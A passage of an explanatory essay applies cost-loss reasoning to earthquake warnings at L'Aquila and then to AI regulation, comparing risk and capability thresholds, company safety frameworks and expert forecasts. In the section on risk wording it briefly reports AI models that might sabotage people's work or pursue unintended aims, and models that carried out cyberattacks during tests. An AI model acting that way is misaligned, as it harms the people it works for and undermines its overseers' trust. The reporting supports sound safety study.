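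Residents heard a different message from Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head. In a television interview recorded before the meeting, he said the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy, and agreed that people could relax with a glass of wine. Seismologists reject this reasoning because small tremors release only a tiny part of the energy of a large earthquake, and a cluster of them slightly raises the chance that a large one will follow.

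On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Relatives later testified that some of the dead would normally have gone outside after that night's tremors, but stayed in bed because of the reassurance. In October 2012 a court convicted De Bernardinis and six experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists abroad saw this as punishment for failing to predict an earthquake, although the prosecution's case concerned the advisers' assessment of the risk and the reassurance given to the public. In 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, and Italy's highest court upheld that ruling in 2015.

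Evacuating the city would probably have been the wrong decision on the evidence available. In *Are short-term evacuations warranted?* (2010), Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi combined the changing chance of an earthquake with estimates of building damage, deaths and the cost of moving people, and found that evacuation would not have been cost-effective. They argued that precautions should concentrate on the weakest buildings on the worst ground.

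A rough calculation with the Vesuvius figures supports the same conclusion. A day away from home costs about €90 a person. The earthquake killed about four in every thousand inhabitants, so with a life valued at €800,000, evacuating the whole city for a day pays only if the chance of such an earthquake that day is above about 3%. Even during a series of tremors, the forecast probability of a large earthquake rarely reaches 1% a day. But for the residents of a fragile stone house that would kill one in 20 of its occupants, the threshold is about 0.2%. If they could sleep in a car and valued the cost of doing so at €10, the threshold would be below 0.03%.

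Officials could therefore have been right not to evacuate while some families were right to spend the night outdoors. A statement that there was no danger presented the officials' decision about the city as a scientific finding, and people with much lower thresholds relied on it.

After the earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission led by the American seismologist Thomas Jordan to advise on earthquake forecasting. Its 2011 report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, recommended giving the public regular, authoritative information about short-term earthquake probabilities, and setting out in advance which protective measures would follow at which probabilities. It distinguished the scientists' job of estimating the hazard from the authorities' job of deciding how to respond. Under such a system, officials in L'Aquila could have announced both that the chance of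 a large earthquake was higher than usual and that they would not evacuate the city.

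## Risk estimates and action thresholds in AI policy

Governments deciding how strictly to regulate advanced AI are in a similar position to the officials in L'Aquila. They face a small and disputed probability of a very large loss, and precautions cost money whether or not the loss would have occurred. The cost-loss model implies that agreeing on the probability would not settle what to do, though people who argue about AI regulation often argue about the probability as if it would.

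### One probability, three votes

Suppose three parties in a parliament agree that AI has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over a given period. They are voting on a safety measure that would cost 0.5% of one year's national output and reduce the risk without eliminating it. As with any partial protection, each party's action threshold is the cost divided by the product of the loss and the share of the risk removed.

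| | Loss, in years of output | Share of the risk removed | Action threshold | Expected saving at 2%, in years of output | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party X | 20 | a quarter | 0.1% | 0.1 | For |
| Party Y | 2 | a quarter | 1% | 0.01 | For |
| Party Z | 2 | a twentieth | 5% | 0.002 | Against |

The measure costs 0.005 years of output. Parties X and Y expect it to save more than that, and Party Z expects it to save less. Party Z can vote against it without accusing the forecasters of exaggerating, and Party X can support it without claiming that the risk is really 20%.

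X and Y put different values on the loss, partly because they disagree about how much the interests of future generations should count. Y and Z value the loss equally but still disagree about whether the measure works, which is a question for forecasters. They could estimate the chance of a catastrophe both with and without the measure, the same two probabilities the dam operator needed. With the measure, the chance would be 1.5% if Y is right and 1.9% if Z is. Politicians would then have to decide only how bad the loss would be and how much to spend on avoiding it.

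### Thresholds in company frameworks and the EU code

Few of the documents that now govern advanced AI are organised this way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish two kinds of limit. A risk threshold caps how likely a given harm may be. American aviation rules, for example, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that would prevent a safe landing. A capability threshold specifies an ability, such as giving a novice useful instructions for making a biological weapon, that would require an AI model's developer to add safeguards.

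*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) confirms that AI developers mostly use capability thresholds. They do so because a company can test whether a model gives correct laboratory instructions, but it cannot test how likely an epidemic is.

A capability threshold still depends on a probability and a judgement about acceptable risk. Suppose a company will accept at most a 0.1% chance a year that its model helps someone start a large epidemic. If it thinks there is a 2% chance that a group will try, it can release a model that gives such a group a 5% chance of success. If it thinks the chance of an attempt is 10%, it can accept only a 1% chance of success, so it needs a stricter threshold. Outsiders who see only the threshold cannot tell whether a company with a lax one accepts more risk or thinks attacks are less likely.

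Koessler and colleagues would have companies do this calculation openly. In 2024 they found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that was. Under their proposal, a company would first choose a risk threshold, then trace how a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold where the risk would become too high. The researchers would not base any decision on the risk estimate alone, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. Exceeding the risk threshold might instead oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests.

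Koessler and colleagues also consider how a fixed limit affects the estimate. A company that sets its limit in advance cannot decide after seeing an estimate that the risk is acceptable. But it then has a reason to produce a low estimate, and the uncertainty is large enough to make one plausible. A weather service can discourage this with a proper scoring rule, because forecasts can soon be compared with the actual weather. For AI catastrophes, Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different people about each step towards a disaster. One person might estimate the chance that a group acquires a pathogen and another the chance that it manages to release it, so that no single person controls the final figure.

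The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines a severe harm as one that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. But it only requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such a harm, and a reader cannot tell whether reducing it to 1% would be enough.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to capabilities. Its third version dropped the company's earlier promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was under control. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about this change between Nathan Calvin, a critic who works on AI policy, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who defended it as necessary for flexibility. A company can have good reasons to change its action threshold, but the change has nothing to do with the probability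 of a catastrophe. Outsiders can see that only if the company states its threshold and its probability estimate separately.

Even a measurable threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic worries that AI will speed up AI research faster than people can keep it safe. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), the company thinks this may become a problem when progress is twice as fast as it was before AI began to accelerate it. In August 2026 Anthropic said that it had not reached that point, though with less confidence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the claim with extensive access to private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the risk of catastrophe from these models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's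 early warning threshold. The two organisations agreed about the danger but differed over the quantity that was supposed to be easier to observe. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* holds that a threshold should be specific enough for evaluators with the same resources to reach the same answer, and this one apparently was not.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, comes closer to the cost-loss model's separation of forecasts from decisions. Developers can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those who sign its safety chapter estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, and separately decide whether the risk is acceptable by comparing it with criteria they wrote down beforehand. The criteria are normally tiers defined by capabilities, and developers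 may add risk estimates to them. At least one tier must be beyond the model's current capabilities, and the developer must leave a safety margin.

The code separates estimating risk from deciding whether it is acceptable, but leaves both to the same company. Developers choose their own acceptance criteria, which they must justify, and may express their estimates in words. The American committee that separated risk assessment from risk management in 1983 also allowed one organisation to do both, but that organisation was a public agency. Koessler and colleagues encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but think regulators are the most legitimate bodies to set them.

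### What "low" means

The language of companies' risk assessments shows how far they separate estimates from thresholds. In 2025 Anthropic assessed whether its models might sabotage people's work, and called the risk very low but not negligible. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company meant that the models did not pose a "significant risk" of actions contributing "significantly" to a later catastrophe. This explanation relies on two further judgements of significance, and one party might consider a probability of 0.1% insignificant while another considers it intolerable.

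Anthropic's later reports break the argument into smaller claims. The August 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) uses at least three kinds of wording about misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend:

- severe misalignment that affects all of a model's behaviour and that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely";
- the expected harm from known misalignment is "low";
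- the company's analysis of possible threats is "sufficient".

The terms "very unlikely", "expected harm" and "sufficient" can all be reasonable, but only "very unlikely" is a forecast, because it describes a probability. "Expected harm" combines a probability with the size of the loss, so it includes a view about what is at stake. "Sufficient" is a judgement that the work is good enough to rely on.

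A word that describes only the probability of disaster should change only when that probability changes. If a cheap new safeguard appears and the probability stays the same, "very unlikely" should still apply. But if "low" means "too low to justify further precautions", a risk that was low yesterday may no longer be low, because precautions now cost less.

The words also cover a wide range of probabilities. The UN's climate panel defines "very unlikely" as anything below 10%. One reader of Anthropic's report might take the phrase to mean 5% and another 0.5%. The report also describes catastrophic harm from this hidden misalignment as "somewhat likely to be mitigated", which both readers might take to mean a 60% chance of mitigation. If unmitigated misalignment always led to a catastrophe, the first reader would put the overall risk at 2% and the second at 0.2%. Party X should act on either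 figure and Party Z on neither, but Party Y, with its threshold of 1%, should act only if the first reader is right.

Between February and August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that the company attributed the change to incidents in which its models carried out cyberattacks during tests. Anthropic also thought the evidence could still support "very low". The direction of the change is informative, but users will find it hard to judge how much to adjust their behaviour because nobody has said how far the probability moved or which rating would lead Anthropic to act differently.

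METR assessed the August rating in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

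The review therefore separates the best estimate, the reasons for it, and how soon it might become wrong, which a single rating of "low" does not distinguish. How soon the estimate might become wrong matters to anyone who can wait before deciding. If the risk is low because the models are weak, it may rise with the next model, whereas proven safeguards might keep it low for longer.

The review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and the reviewers called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A private forecaster whose client could block publication of a forecast would face similar questions about independence.

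METR had reached a similar mixed verdict on an earlier report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's staff survey was small and vaguely worded, and that the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the report if it had been the only evidence, but accepted the rating because later tests of the model supported it and nobody had reported the model automating a whole field.

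Numbers can also confuse people if the event is vague. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI could kill all humans. *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, 2026) reports the estimate as more than 10%, while *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reports it as 10% within ten years without proper safeguards. Hubinger also said that current risks were low. The two statements are consistent because one concerns today's models and the other a future in which AI is far more powerful. But someone who hears only "10%" and someone who hears only "low" will think that Anthropic's staff disagree.

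### A probability with safeguards and without

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in 2025, shows what a properly defined forecast for AI policy can look like. In this survey, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the probability in 2028 of an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, and that kills more than 100,000. They gave estimates under several conditions, which included different safeguards and different abilities of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

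| Condition | Median expert's annual probability |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% |
| Language models reach certain abilities | 1.5% |
| The same abilities, with safeguards | 0.4% |

One of the abilities was matching a leading team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The safeguards combined mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders with protections on the AI models.

The last two rows give the two numbers that parties Y and Z lacked. Safeguards would cut the annual risk by 1.1 percentage points, which would save an average of 1,100 lives a year if an epidemic kills 100,000 people. American officials value a life at around $10 million in such calculations, so at that value the safeguards are worth buying if they cost less than $11 billion a year. At the €800,000 per life that Marzocchi and Woo used for Vesuvius, the limit falls to about €0.9 billion. A country with cheaper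 screening or a higher value for life can use the same forecasts, and the biologists don't have to decide what a life is worth.

These figures are rough for two reasons. An epidemic in the study could kill far more than 100,000 people, which would make safeguards worth more. The study also reports medians, but the cost-loss rule needs an average. If three experts say 0.1%, 0.3% and 5%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 1.8%. It is disputed whether the median or the average better represents the group's knowledge, since one extreme forecaster can dominate an average.

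### Working out a threshold from the stakes

Some researchers have instead asked what would be worth paying, or risking, given what is at stake. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million value that American policymakers put on a life. A person should therefore be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than a year's output per head. If the danger is spread over twenty years, spending 5% of output a year adds up to about the same amount. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

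These figures imply that a life is worth at least 100 years of output per head, five times Party X's valuation of the loss. Suppose a country spends 1% of its output on AI safety each year for ten years, a total of a tenth of a year's output. If the programme halves the risk, it is worthwhile when the chance of everyone dying exceeds 0.1/(0.5 × 100), or 0.2%. This action threshold is 0.5% if the programme removes a fifth of the risk, and 2% if it removes a twentieth.

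Jones's full model also allows for spending that becomes less effective as it grows, and in most of its scenarios, spending at least 1% of output a year is justified even if nobody values future generations. The best amount depends heavily on the assumptions. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, an investor's summary of Jones's results, gives 8.3% of output a year when the risk is half the size first assumed, 5.9% when spending removes a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% when future generations count.

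The weakest input is the share of the risk that spending can remove, because nobody has measured it. The value of a life is also uncertain, because economists infer it from choices about small risks, such as the extra pay people require to do dangerous work, and Jones applies it to the death of everyone at once. The United States spends far less on asteroid defense than these values would justify, so either the spending is too low or voters do not value the loss this way.

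If the loss includes every person who might ever live, the probability threshold for any affordable measure is close to zero, so even a one-in-a-billion risk would justify great sacrifices. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments cannot base policy on this reasoning, because it would impose extreme burdens on people alive now. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes.

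The cost of a precaution also includes any benefits it delays. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers whether people alive today should want superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, given that it might kill them. He compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will eventually die without medical advances that it might bring.

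Bostrom's simplest model compares life expectancies. People have about 40 years left on average, but they could expect about 1,400 if superintelligence succeeded in keeping death rates at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. Building it therefore lengthens the average life as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. This threshold is an ordinary cost-loss ratio. The cost is the 1,360 expected years that refusing to build gives up for certain, and the loss is the 1,400 expected years lost if building ends in catastrophe, so refusing is better only when the chance of catastrophe is above 1,360/1,400. The threshold depends almost entirely on the assumed benefit.

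| Life expectancy if superintelligence goes well | Life expectancy without it | Risk above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 40 years | 97% |
| 60 years | 40 years | 33% |
| 42 years | 40 years | 5% |

Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, a figure that comes from his simplest model. That model ignores who gains and who loses, and it values the thousandth year of life as much as the tenth. His later models correct for both, and for people's preference for sooner benefits, and he still finds that high probabilities of catastrophe are often worth accepting.

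Those models also include the option of waiting, just as an organiser may be able to wait from Thursday to Friday before deciding whether to cancel an event. About 0.8% of the world's people die each year, so roughly that share would miss any benefit for each year of delay. If the risk of catastrophe today is 20%, waiting a year is worthwhile in the simple model only if safety research in that year cuts the risk by more than about 0.65 percentage points. For many parameter settings, Bostrom finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. That makes sense if researchers learn most about safety once they have a nearly finished system to study.

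The conclusion has angered people who think the risk is high. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls arguments for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Other critics object that Bostrom starts by counting only people who already exist. Someone who cares about grandchildren not yet born, or about humanity continuing, loses far more in a catastrophe than 40 years of life, so their threshold would be much lower. Critics can make this argument without disputing any of Bostrom's probabilities. Jones's and Bostrom's conclusions differ largely because Jones, writing on safety spending, asks how much it is worth spending to reduce a risk, while Bostrom asks how much risk is worth running for a benefit.

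Jones had also considered the second question in an earlier model of how much existential risk people should tolerate in return for faster economic growth. *'The AI Dilemma'* explains and extends that model for non-economists. In the extended version, society can pause to work on safety, and the economy can grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk. Similarly, the action threshold in Bostrom's table falls when life without superintelligence improves, because people give up less by refusing it.

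### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

All these calculations need a probability. In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody has a usable one for this risk. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, as insurers do, or on a well-tested theory, as astronomers do for asteroids. Human extinction caused by AI has no precedent and no such theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting numbers as guesses that look more scientific than they are.

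Estimates of the risk from AI differ widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record of forecasting ordinary events, put it at 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

Calibration offers little help because it requires a track record. If a forecaster says 2% and nothing happens, the forecast might have been perfect or ten times too high. A good record on elections and wars is not enough, since people can forecast common events well and rare ones poorly. Forecasts of many unrelated rare events could provide some evidence. If someone gives 2% to each of 100 such events and none happens, the forecasts look too high, because that result would occur only 13% of the time if they were well calibrated. If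 the true chance of each event were 0.2%, it would occur 82% of the time. But this tests how well the forecaster judges rare events in general, not how well they understand AI.

Forecasters can also be tested on steps that might lead to a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute asked participants to predict the results of a randomised trial, run by Active Site, of whether access to language models helped people with laboratory work. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the superforecasters were more accurate than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After participants saw the results and one another's forecasts, their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak became notably closer together, and most fell slightly.

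That is some evidence that estimates of AI risk respond to facts. It is also a reason for users to give the specialists' numbers less weight than their credentials suggest. But forecasters expected that even if a future trial showed a fivefold benefit from AI, the chance of an outbreak would only double, so predicting the trial correctly is weak evidence that the outbreak probability is right.

When a probability is unreliable, a user can first work out the threshold and then check whether it falls within the disputed range. Suppose the three parties treat the tournament's 0.38% and 3% as the lowest and highest credible chances of the catastrophe.

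| | Action threshold | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party X | 0.1% | Act | Act |
| Party Y | 1% | Do not act | Act |
| Party Z | 5% | Do not act | Do not act |

X and Z can vote without knowing who is right, and only Y would gain from a better forecast. Y can also use a rule for ranges of probabilities, such as avoiding the option with the largest possible average loss. At a probability of 3%, the measure would save Y 0.015 years of output, three times its cost, so under that rule Y would vote for it.

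The method is less helpful when the other inputs are as uncertain as the probability. The share of the risk that a measure removes and the size of the loss are guesses, and moving from Y's guess about effectiveness to Z's raises the threshold fivefold. A party could also choose a guess to put the threshold outside the disputed range. Still, the method makes the argument more precise, because the parties have to state which assumption would change their vote.

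Refusing to use a probability does not avoid the problem either. If Party Y votes against the measure because the estimates are unreliable, the result is the same as if it believed the risk was below 1%. If it votes in favour as a precaution, it acts as though the risk were higher. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a vote need not rest on an expected-expense calculation, and that a government that says "we do not know" is more honest than one that says "2%".

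Kapoor and Narayanan recommended choosing policies that make sense across the whole range of probability estimates, including a negligible one. They kept to this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, rejecting cost-benefit analysis based on such estimates and arguing for resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better disease surveillance, for example, would help against natural epidemics as well as engineered ones.

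The cost-loss model supports such policies because they have low thresholds. If a measure costs 0.01% of a year's output instead of 0.5%, Party Z's threshold falls from 5% to 0.1%, which is below the lowest estimate in the tournament, so all three parties should vote for it. If a measure's other benefits cover its cost, it is worth adopting whatever the probability of the AI risk.

The approach cannot settle decisions about expensive measures, such as halting the development of more powerful models. A halt is attractive if the probability of catastrophe is high and wasteful if it is low, so no single choice suits the whole range of estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor think that governments should not impose costly restrictions on such weak evidence. Someone who accepts Jones's valuation of the loss could answer that larger potential losses justify restrictions on weaker evidence, and that waiting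 for reliable probabilities is itself a decision with a large expected loss. Better forecasts alone would not resolve this disagreement, because the two sides also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof when the probability is unknown.

### Whose costs and losses

The company that develops an AI model usually decides whether to release it, and the company's cost-loss ratio differs from the public's. Suppose delaying a release by a few months would halve the risk of a disaster that would do $1 trillion of damage. The delay would cost the developer $5 billion in profit and the public another $10 billion in benefits from the model. If the disaster happened, the developer would lose only the $100 billion it was worth.

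- The developer's threshold is 5/(0.5 × 100), or 10%.
- The threshold for society as a whole is 15/(0.5 × 1,000), or 3%.

At an agreed risk of 5%, the developer should release the model immediately if it considers only its own interests, but society as a whole would be better off if the developer waited. An honest forecast does not resolve this conflict. It could be resolved by making the developer liable for the full damage, if the developer could pay, or by having a regulator apply the public's threshold.

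A developer can also be too cautious. If the public stood to lose $60 billion in benefits from the delay, society's threshold would be 65/500, or 13%, which is higher than the developer's. Koessler and colleagues note that a company's revenue may not reflect benefits such as scientific discoveries. For very powerful AI, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds, more worryingly, that a risk of a few per cent can be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept still higher risks.

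Competition also changes the ratio, because it affects how much of the risk a precaution removes. A company that pauses alone may prevent very little, because its rivals carry on. Like Party Z, it then has a threshold of 5%. If all the leading companies paused together, the same sacrifice by each might remove a quarter of the risk, and the threshold would fall to 1%. With the risk at 2%, each company could be right not to pause alone, even though all of them would do better to pause together.

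This is roughly the argument between AI companies and some of their critics. Amodei defends building powerful AI by arguing that a responsible company at the frontier can raise standards across the industry. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that warns about superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), he accepts that the right course for a company that cannot stop its rivals is unclear, but argues that it must do all it can to change those circumstances. In cost-loss terms, it should work to increase the share of the risk that a joint precaution would remove. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies measure the risk from their own AI model against the risk that rivals will create anyway, each may behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

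Soares also objects to Amodei's description of the chance that things go wrong as "not all that high". The phrase is too vague to use as a forecast, and a decision-maker would need to know whose standard it reflects. Someone who will earn a fortune if things go well may accept a chance that is far too high for someone who will not.

The hospital, the shop and the builder could each choose how to respond to a 20% chance of ice, but people cannot choose individually when a risk reaches everyone. If a company anywhere releases a powerful AI system, even people who think it is too dangerous will be exposed to it, while a government ban would deny its benefits to everyone who wants them. One body therefore has to choose a single threshold for people whose own thresholds differ, as officials do when deciding whether to evacuate a city.

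In Bostrom's simple model, people's thresholds for acceptable risk can differ widely. Suppose superintelligence would add 20 years to everyone's life if it went well. Someone with 8 years left should want it built if the risk of catastrophe is below 20/28, or 71%. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is 20/80, or 25%. At a risk of 40%, the older person should want it built and the younger person should not, even if they agree about every fact and consider only their own lives.

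The decision also depends on how people's thresholds are combined. If a country has three equally large groups, two that reason like Party Z and one like Party X, a majority vote will reject the safety measure at an agreed risk of 2%. Adding up costs and losses favours the measure, because Party X's supporters have so much at stake that the average expected saving is about 0.035 years of output, seven times the cost. Neither forecasters nor AI companies have any special authority to choose between these methods.

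Regulators in other industries have set inconsistent limits on acceptable risk. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable annual probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry. British rules for transporting dangerous substances were at the lenient end, and Swiss rules for tunnels and fixed installations were at the strict end. For AI, a regulator would also have to decide which harms and which period the limit covers, and whether to count only the risk that AI adds. Until a public body sets a limit, companies' decisions will in effect continue to set the acceptable level of risk.
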